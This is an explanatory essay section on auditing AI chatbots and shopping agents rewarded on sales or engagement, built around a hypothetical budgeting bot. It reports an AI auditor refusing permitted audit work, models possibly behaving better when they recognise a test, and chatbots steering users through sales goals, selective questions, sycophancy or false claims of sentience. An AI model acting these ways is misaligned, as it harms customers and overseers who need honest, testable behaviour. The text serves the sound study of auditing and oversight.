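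Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. This seems too strong, because most people in every group preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were no worse or more expensive than the others, and the experiment measures whether the chatbots steered people but not whether this harmed them. The second offer is still a good way to measure regret. A retailer could copy it by telling customers who paid to promote a product and then reminding them of their right to return it.

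### Putting a price on one sentence

A buyer's agent may have no sponsor, but it still reads descriptions that sellers write. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much one plausible sentence in a description is worth to the seller:

1. They created pairs of products with the same price, rating and specifications.
2. They added a sentence, or "cue", to one product's description.
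3. They asked a model which of the two it would recommend to a customer.
4. They raised the price of the product with the cue in steps, up to 26% above the other.
5. They found the premium at which the model chose that product only half the time, and called it the cue's price-equivalent.

They used six pairs of headphones and six of coffee machines, and asked 24 times for each pair and price. Each product carried the cue in half the trials and appeared first in half. The main results for GPT-4o were:

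| Sentence added | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." (or "coffee experts") | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the rival's card read "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% | Over 26% |
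| A neutral sentence about a printed serial number | 2.0% | 1.5% |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the best-seller claim was worth about $17. When prices were equal, GPT-4o always chose the product with this claim, but it also nearly always chose the one with the serial-number sentence. An auditor who tested only at equal prices would have rated the two sentences the same.

Suppose an auditor tests a new claim on a $150 vacuum cleaner. The agent chooses it 70% of the time at a premium of 8%, and 45% of the time at 12%. To reach 50%, the rate has to fall by 20 of the 25 points between these results, so the price-equivalent is four-fifths of the way from 8% to 12%. That is 8% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%, or $16.80. The average buyer's loss is a separate figure. If the seller charges 8% more, 700 of every 1,000 buyers whose agents face this choice pay an extra $12 each. Their total loss is $8,400, an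 average of $8.40 across all 1,000 buyers.

Whether this money is wasted depends on the claim. If 10,000 people really did buy the headphones, that is some evidence of quality, and a careful shopper might pay a little more for them, though the model could not check the figure. The sentences about keeping and returning are better evidence of a flaw because they give the same information in different words.

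Results from GPT-4o may not hold for other models. The best-seller claim offset a price difference of 13.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 1.8% for Claude Sonnet and 2.0% for Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet chose the product that was nearly out of stock only 19% of the time. Amazon's Nova Micro continued to favour the best-seller at more than double the price, but largely because price had little effect on its choices. When two identical products differed in price by 10%, it chose the more expensive one 44% of the time.

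The percentages are also rough. Rewording the question moved the stronger results by up to 8 points, and six pairs of products per category is a small sample. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and a real agent might read reviews or compare dozens of products. The method is still useful because a developer can rerun it on each new agent.

Sellers' efforts may also cancel each other out. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found that authoritative wording, such as an invented claim of clinical evidence, could make models recommend a lesser-known brand over a famous one. When every seller used such wording, the models went back to recommending the famous brand. Each seller still has a reason to make such claims, even though none gains when all do.

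The order in which products are listed also influences the models' choices, and the platform controls that order. When Buecheler and colleagues removed the added sentences, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the price-sensitive models and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. A shopping site could sell the first position to the highest bidder without changing any product description.

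## Designing an audit for an AI product measured on engagement or sales

An audit of an AI product has to connect a number the company rewards with something that happens to its customers. A workable order is:

1. List the metrics that decide pay, launches and training rewards.
2. Name the cheapest harmful way to raise each one.
3. Choose a counter-metric that the product team does not control.
4. Test paired versions of the product that differ only in the incentive.
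5. Read a sample of conversations.
6. Ask customers later whether they wanted what they bought.
7. Settle in advance who receives the result and who can stop a release.

Tally is a hypothetical budgeting chatbot with a million monthly users. It is free for 20 messages a day, and it offers a $12-a-month plan during conversations. About 2% of its users have told it that they are behind on their rent.

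### Metrics, shortcuts and counter-metrics

The auditor should start by reading the bonus plan, the launch checklist, the definition of the training reward and the system prompt. Interviews with staff can add to this, particularly on what gets people promoted or dismissed, since Wells Fargo's bonuses were small and its staff mostly feared losing their jobs. Companies rarely publish system prompts, but *AISPA* (2026) proposes that developers submit them confidentially to independent auditors before launch, to be checked for manipulation and conflicts of interest. Reading the prompt takes little effort and can sometimes settle the question, but it can't reveal an incentive that the company applied in training.

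For Tally, the first three steps might produce this table:

| Metric | What depends on it | Cheapest harmful way to raise it | Counter-metric | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New subscriptions | Product team's bonuses | Tell people behind on rent that the plan will clear their debts | Subscribers who later say they did not want or understand the plan | Outside survey firm |
| Users who return within a week | Which version launches | End each chat with a vague warning about tomorrow's balance | Users who have to repeat that they want to leave | Data staff outside the product team |
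| Thumbs-up ratings | Training reward | Approve spending the user cannot afford | Unaffordable plans that Tally endorses | Debt advisers hired by the auditor |

Auditors should check the easiest shortcut first because staff under pressure, or a model in training, will probably find it before anything more elaborate. AI can help auditors list possible shortcuts. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students looked for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without AI help. They tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack with help and 2.5 without. But six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, so auditors should write down their own ideas before asking a model for more.

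People disagree about whether to pay staff for good counter-metrics. Georgetown Law (2025), in proposals on chatbot sycophancy, recommends tying safety outcomes to the performance metrics of employees and leaders. But when Wells Fargo tied bonuses to a measure of account quality, some bankers faked the measure. The recommendation seems safe only where outsiders measure the outcomes.

### Paired versions

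To learn whether the sales goal changes Tally's advice, the auditor needs two versions that are otherwise identical. One system prompt tells the chatbot to encourage users to take the paid plan, and the other omits that sentence. The auditor runs the same 400 scripted conversations through both. In half of them the user is comfortably off, and in the other half the user is behind on rent. Tally pushes the plan in these shares of conversations:

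| User's situation | Without the sales goal | With the sales goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortably off | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Behind on rent | 10% | 45% | +35 points |

The goal makes Tally pushier with everyone, but its effect is 15 points larger on the people who can least afford the plan. With 200 conversations in each group, this result is unlikely to be due to chance. But a model's replies vary from run to run, so the auditor should fix the number of trials beforehand and store every reply, as Maier and colleagues did. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to stop when the numbers look right.

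*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) used a similar design to study which questions a shopping assistant asks. One model asked an imaginary shopper a question. A second model then chose between two products without knowing which had a sponsor. Only the first model's instructions changed. With neutral instructions, the sponsored product won in 40% of 40 cases. The figure was still 40% when the first model was told that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product, but that it should stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the first model was told to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's. By Li's scoring, the shopper got a worse product in all 12 cases where the choice changed.

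An AI judge read 20 of the cases with slanted questions and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, but in five of them the shopper had still lost more than Li's tolerance allowed. In Li's example, the assistant asks two people choosing headphones whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both truthfully answer comfort. One of them cares most about a third feature, on which the rival pair is better, but the assistant never asks about it. The two transcripts are identical, so nobody could tell from them which person got the wrong headphones. On a separate measure, the same judge noticed that all 20 questions left out an important trade-off. Tally's auditor should therefore also grade what the chatbot fails to ask, such as whether the user has debts.

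Li's shoppers and products were artificial, and the harmful version followed explicit instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how common such steering is. The mild instruction was harmless in the experiment, so commercial instructions can differ a lot in their effects, and an auditor has to test the company's actual wording.

The two versions an audit compares should differ in only one respect. In the trial behind *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), the same model guided people's reflections on their careers under two system prompts. The second prompt told it not to be overly agreeable, but also shortened its replies and gave it a different role. That design was fine for studying whether the model followed its instructions, but an auditor could not have used it to work out which change made the model less flattering.

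An incentive in the training reward is much harder to isolate, because the company has to train a second model without that incentive. Developers often make several candidate models before a launch, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update, so the auditor can ask for two whose training differed only in the reward.

### Testing the product that customers use

Researchers usually test a chatbot through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages to the model automatically. Customers use an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Princeton University, compared these two forms of access. The model Kimi K2 played users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 scenarios. Each scenario ran for 20 turns with GPT-4o and with GPT-5, through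 both ChatGPT and the API, making 56 conversations. Research assistants copied every ChatGPT message across by hand. Two assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy, and four helpful ones, including pushing back.

GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it suggested outside help about 40 times less often. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT than through the API. An auditor therefore can't test through the API and correct the results by a standard amount, even though these API models exist to let people evaluate the ones in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's documentation.

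The length of the test also mattered. In ChatGPT, the two models suggested help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A five-turn test would have made GPT-4o look better, but a user who has been spiralling for an hour probably needs the suggestion more than one who has just started talking.

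The results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in procedure may explain some of the change. Still, any audit report should give the date and the exact version tested.

With 14 conversations per condition, the smaller differences are uncertain. The researchers also used temporary chats, so they could not test how ChatGPT's memory of past conversations affected its replies. Tally's auditor should run at least some tests through the app, on accounts with several weeks of history.

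### How many conversations to read

Suppose 0.1% of Tally's conversations harm the user. The chance that *n* random conversations include at least one harmful one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 conversations this is 63%, so the auditor has a 37% chance of sampling none.

An auditor who finds no harmful conversations in a sample of 1,000 still can't confidently rule out a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful conversations in every million. At that rate, about 5% of samples of this size would contain no harmful conversations.

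Sampling is far more efficient when the auditor knows which users are likely to be harmed. If 0.1% of all conversations are harmful, and all of those are with users who are behind on rent, who have 2% of the conversations, then 5% of those users' conversations are harmful (0.1% ÷ 2%).

| Sample drawn from | Conversations read | Harmful ones expected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
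| All users | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| All users | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| Users behind on rent | 59 | 3 | 95% |
| Users behind on rent | 1,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |

The auditor could be wrong about who is vulnerable, so drawing a second sample from everyone else is safer. If 1,000 conversations with users behind on rent include 50 harmful ones, that group contributes about 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate of harmful conversations. If 1,000 conversations with other users include none, those users could still contribute up to 0.3 points. The overall rate is then between 0.1% and 0.4%, ignoring the sampling error in the first group.

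All this assumes that readers recognise harm when they see it. If they miss half of it, the 63% falls to 39%.

### People and AI as graders

Human graders often disagree. When Kirgis and colleagues compared their two graders' scores reply by reply, the correlation was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their main findings held whichever grader they used, so noisy grading can be good enough for comparing two versions, but it is much less suitable for estimating how often harm occurs.

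AI graders can create a false appearance of agreement. In Park and colleagues' experiment, one model flagged possible failures and suggested a category for each, and a second drafted the reports. The students chose the same category as the model in 96% of flagged cases and submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the AI-written reports.

The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with AI help, but the students themselves decided which attacks had succeeded. They may have found more failures, or using the model may have made them more willing to call a reply a failure. They also rated 43% of replies as high or critical severity with AI help, compared with 14% without it. The researchers suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. As a simple precaution, Tally could have two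 people record their verdicts before they see the model's, then discuss the cases where they differ.

Software is still the only practical way to screen millions of conversations. Suppose a classifier processes a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it flags 80% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest, it produces 800 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Only about 7% of the flags are correct, and a company that reported the total number of flags would overstate the harm more than tenfold. People reading 500 randomly chosen flags would discover that most are false, but they would not find the 200 harmful conversations the classifier missed. The classifier should apply a fixed rule rather than a percentile threshold, for the same reason as at Wells Fargo.

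### Mystery shopping

Real conversations contain only what users happened to ask, so an auditor who wants to see how a product treats a particular kind of customer can send in mystery shoppers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) did this with the nine large banking groups that must by law offer basic accounts without fees or overdrafts. For the FCA's *Basic Bank Accounts* (2026), shoppers made 272 branch visits and 26 telephone calls. They posed as people without a bank account who either lacked a fixed address and standard identification or were going through bankruptcy. The FCA assessed how staff responded to the customer's circumstances, whether they recognised that a basic account might fit, what they explained, and how they handled identification.

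It rated 28% of the contacts good or very good, 38% fair and 34% poor or very poor. The shoppers also had questions, agreed beforehand, that should have led staff to mention the basic account. In 29% of contacts, staff mentioned it only after such a question, and in about 15% they did not mention it even then. If the shoppers had opened with these questions, they would have missed the cases where staff mentioned the account only when prompted.

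The FCA does not claim that sales incentives caused this. A bank has little reason to promote an account without fees or overdrafts, but poor training could produce the same result.

The nine groups averaged about 33 of the 298 contacts each, so a group's share of poor ratings would have a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points, which is too wide to rank the groups fairly. The FCA gave each firm its own results but published only the totals. The banks' trade body, UK Finance, will lead reviews of progress after six and twelve months, while the FCA follows up separately on each firm's plan. A second round of mystery shopping would be more convincing than a review led by the firms' own trade body.

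The shopper testing Tally could say that she is behind on rent and wants help with a budget. The auditor first records whether Tally mentions, unprompted, that the free version would be enough. The shopper then asks, "Do I need to pay for this?" Testing a chatbot is much cheaper than visiting branches, so the auditor could repeat the script hundreds of times.

### Asking subscribers later

A month after a trial of the new version, an outside firm asks 10,000 people who subscribed during it whether they had wanted the plan. 4,000 reply, and 800 of them say they did not want it or did not understand what they were buying. That is 20% of those who replied, but the true share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 6,000 who did not reply would have said the same, to 68%, if all of them would have. Surveying 100,000 subscribers would not narrow this range if 60% still did not reply.

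Following up with a small sample of the subscribers who did not reply would narrow the range. Suppose the firm phones a random 300 of the 6,000 and reaches 240, of whom 36 disown the plan. The share of the 300 who disown it is between 12% (36 people) and 32% (adding the 60 it could not reach). Applying those shares to all 6,000 and adding the original 800 gives between 1,520 and 2,720 people, or 15% to 27% of subscribers. Sampling error widens the range by two or three points at each end.

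The message should state the price and let people cancel regardless of their answer, so that nobody has to claim they were misled in order to cancel. It should also disclose that the chatbot had a sales goal, because some of the shoppers Salvi and colleagues studied changed their minds only when they learned which books had sponsors. Even a frank question will miss people who are pleased with bad advice. A user whom Tally wrongly told she could afford a holiday may happily confirm her subscription.

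### Who can stop the release

The company should write its stopping rule before anyone sees the results. Tally's board might block a release if the sales goal's effect is over 5 points larger for people behind on rent than for other users, or if over 10% of new subscribers disown the plan. The trial version fails both tests. The gap is 15 points, and at least 13% of new subscribers disown the plan after allowing for sampling error. The auditor sends the report to the head of product and the board's audit committee on the same day, so that nobody can soften it before the committee reads it. Only the committee can overrule the result, and it has to give its reasons in writing.

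Georgetown Law recommends that companies record who authorised each release, and it asks how often safety reviews have overridden commercial priorities. The number of overrides is a good test of whether a review committee has any power. If the committee hasn't delayed anything in several years, either the product teams have been unusually careful or it has no real power.

The audit committee should also hire the auditor, for several years at a fixed fee, so that the auditor does not lose next year's work over one harsh report. Colleagues from another product team are a poor substitute, as Bank of Baroda's audit by branch staff showed. A drawback of the EU's platform audits is that platforms choose their own auditors. Georgetown Law would prefer government agencies to carry out audits, or at least to be able to review them. That would remove the commercial conflict, but the agencies would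 need to recruit enough people who understand the products.

Even a good auditor can be ignored. In the Chartered IIA's *Internal Control Failure!* (2026), the British professional body for internal auditors reviewed the 97 fines that the FCA issued from 2021 to 2025. It found that 52 of them referred to failures of internal control. In "multiple cases", a number it does not specify, internal auditors or other reviewers had already identified the weakness:

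- GT Bank's auditors reported in 2015 that about 8,000 records were missing from daily screening, and the bank did not do enough about it.
- Starling Bank's auditors found serious weaknesses in its controls on financial crime, but the board did not get a clear enough account of them.
- TSB closed some audit actions before it had fully dealt with the problems.
- Nationwide's auditors raised concerns in 2016 about customers using personal accounts for business. The fine came in 2025.

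Most of these cases concern money laundering, so they are only indirect evidence about sales incentives. Firms that acted on warnings are also less likely to appear in a list of fines, and the list can't show how often companies ignore their auditors. Still, the Chartered IIA sensibly advises auditors to close a finding only when there is solid evidence of a fix, and to take it back to the chief executive and the audit committee if nothing happens. For Tally, the finding would stay open until a new paired test shows a smaller gap, even if the system prompt had been edited.

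Some problems will reach an auditor only through staff. A contractor who rates Tally's replies may notice that the guidelines reward pushing the paid plan. Georgetown Law wants companies to tell employees and contractors how to take unresolved safety concerns to regulators without retaliation, and to disclose how many such reports they receive. Wells Fargo had a busy ethics line, but its investigators mostly pursued individual offenders. Reports about incentives should therefore go to people who can change them.

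### What outsiders can see

Most of this design needs the company's cooperation. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that researchers can study a social media feed from outside because many posts are public, while only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Outsiders can run test accounts, but these can't show how many real users are behind on rent or what Tally tells them after six months.

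Companies that grant access voluntarily can later withdraw it. Belli notes that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free academic access to its API in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle monitoring tool in 2024. He adds that the main AI laws in the EU and California rely largely on companies' own assessments.

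Users can also donate their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and such claims were much more common in longer conversations. Donated logs provide direct evidence of what these people read, which tests with simulated users cannot. But many participants came from a support group, so the 21.2% figure can't be used to estimate the rate for ordinary users. Donors can also reveal secrets about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

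Mandated access would solve the selection problem, because an auditor could draw a random sample. The EU's Digital Services Act will give approved researchers some of ChatGPT's data, though perhaps not private chats. The privacy objection is serious, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, and deleting their names does not always hide who they are.

A reasonable compromise is to let the auditor's software run inside the company's systems and release only counts, such as how often Tally pushes the plan on users behind on rent. People would read full conversations only with the users' consent. These donated chats would help check the software's accuracy, though it may perform differently on chats from users who don't volunteer. This gives up some accuracy to protect privacy, which seems right for routine audits. A regulator that already has good evidence of serious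 harm could justify reading more.

### When teams or models learn the test

An audit score can become a target like any other metric. Suppose Tally's engineers train the model on last year's 400 audit scripts. The extra pressure on people behind on rent falls from 15 points to 2 on those scripts but is still 12 on newly written ones, so most of the apparent improvement came from training on the test scripts.

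Auditors therefore need two sets of scripts. The responsible-AI specialists whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to replay successful attacks after a fix, which is a good way to check whether an old fault has returned. Scripts the product team has never seen are better for estimating how the product behaves now. The company should know in advance what standard the audit will apply, but it doesn't need to see these new scripts.

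Models may also behave better when a conversation looks like a test. If Tally's scripts all open with a tidy summary of the user's income and debts, the model could respond to that pattern instead of the person's situation. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what AI models find when they audit other models can depend on the background material they receive. In that study, AI judges also scored how realistic each scenario was and whether the audited model seemed aware of being tested. An auditor can use such scores to discard unconvincing scripts, but a model might recognise a test without showing it. The best check is to compare the scripted results with real conversations of the same kind. If Tally pushes the plan on 10% of scripted users who are behind on rent but 40% of real ones, the auditor should distrust the scripts.

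In the same study, GPT-5.6, acting as the auditor, refused to carry out some audits of harmful compliance, which left the researchers without results for two planned conditions. An audit team that dropped the refused cases without reporting them could end up testing only the mildest ones.

### Cost

Careful testing takes a lot of labour. Kirgis and colleagues thank 17 undergraduate research assistants for coding just 56 conversations. If two people each spend ten minutes on each of Tally's 2,000 sampled conversations, they need about 670 hours, or roughly $27,000 at $40 an hour. The 300 follow-up calls might add $3,000. If 15% of the 10,000 trial subscribers did not want the plan, they are paying a total of $18,000 a month, so the audit costs less than two months of unwanted fees.

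Auditing is harder for a small company because detecting a harm rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 random conversations whether a product has ten thousand users or a hundred million. A start-up could begin with the 59 conversations from its most vulnerable group, which two people could read in about ten hours each, and run a larger audit if they find anything.

Because a model can change within weeks, one thorough audit a year is not enough. Tally could repeat the paired test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the reward. The scripts already exist, so each repeat would mostly take computing time and a few days of reading. The larger sample and the subscriber survey could remain annual, with an extra round whenever the paired test's results get noticeably worse.
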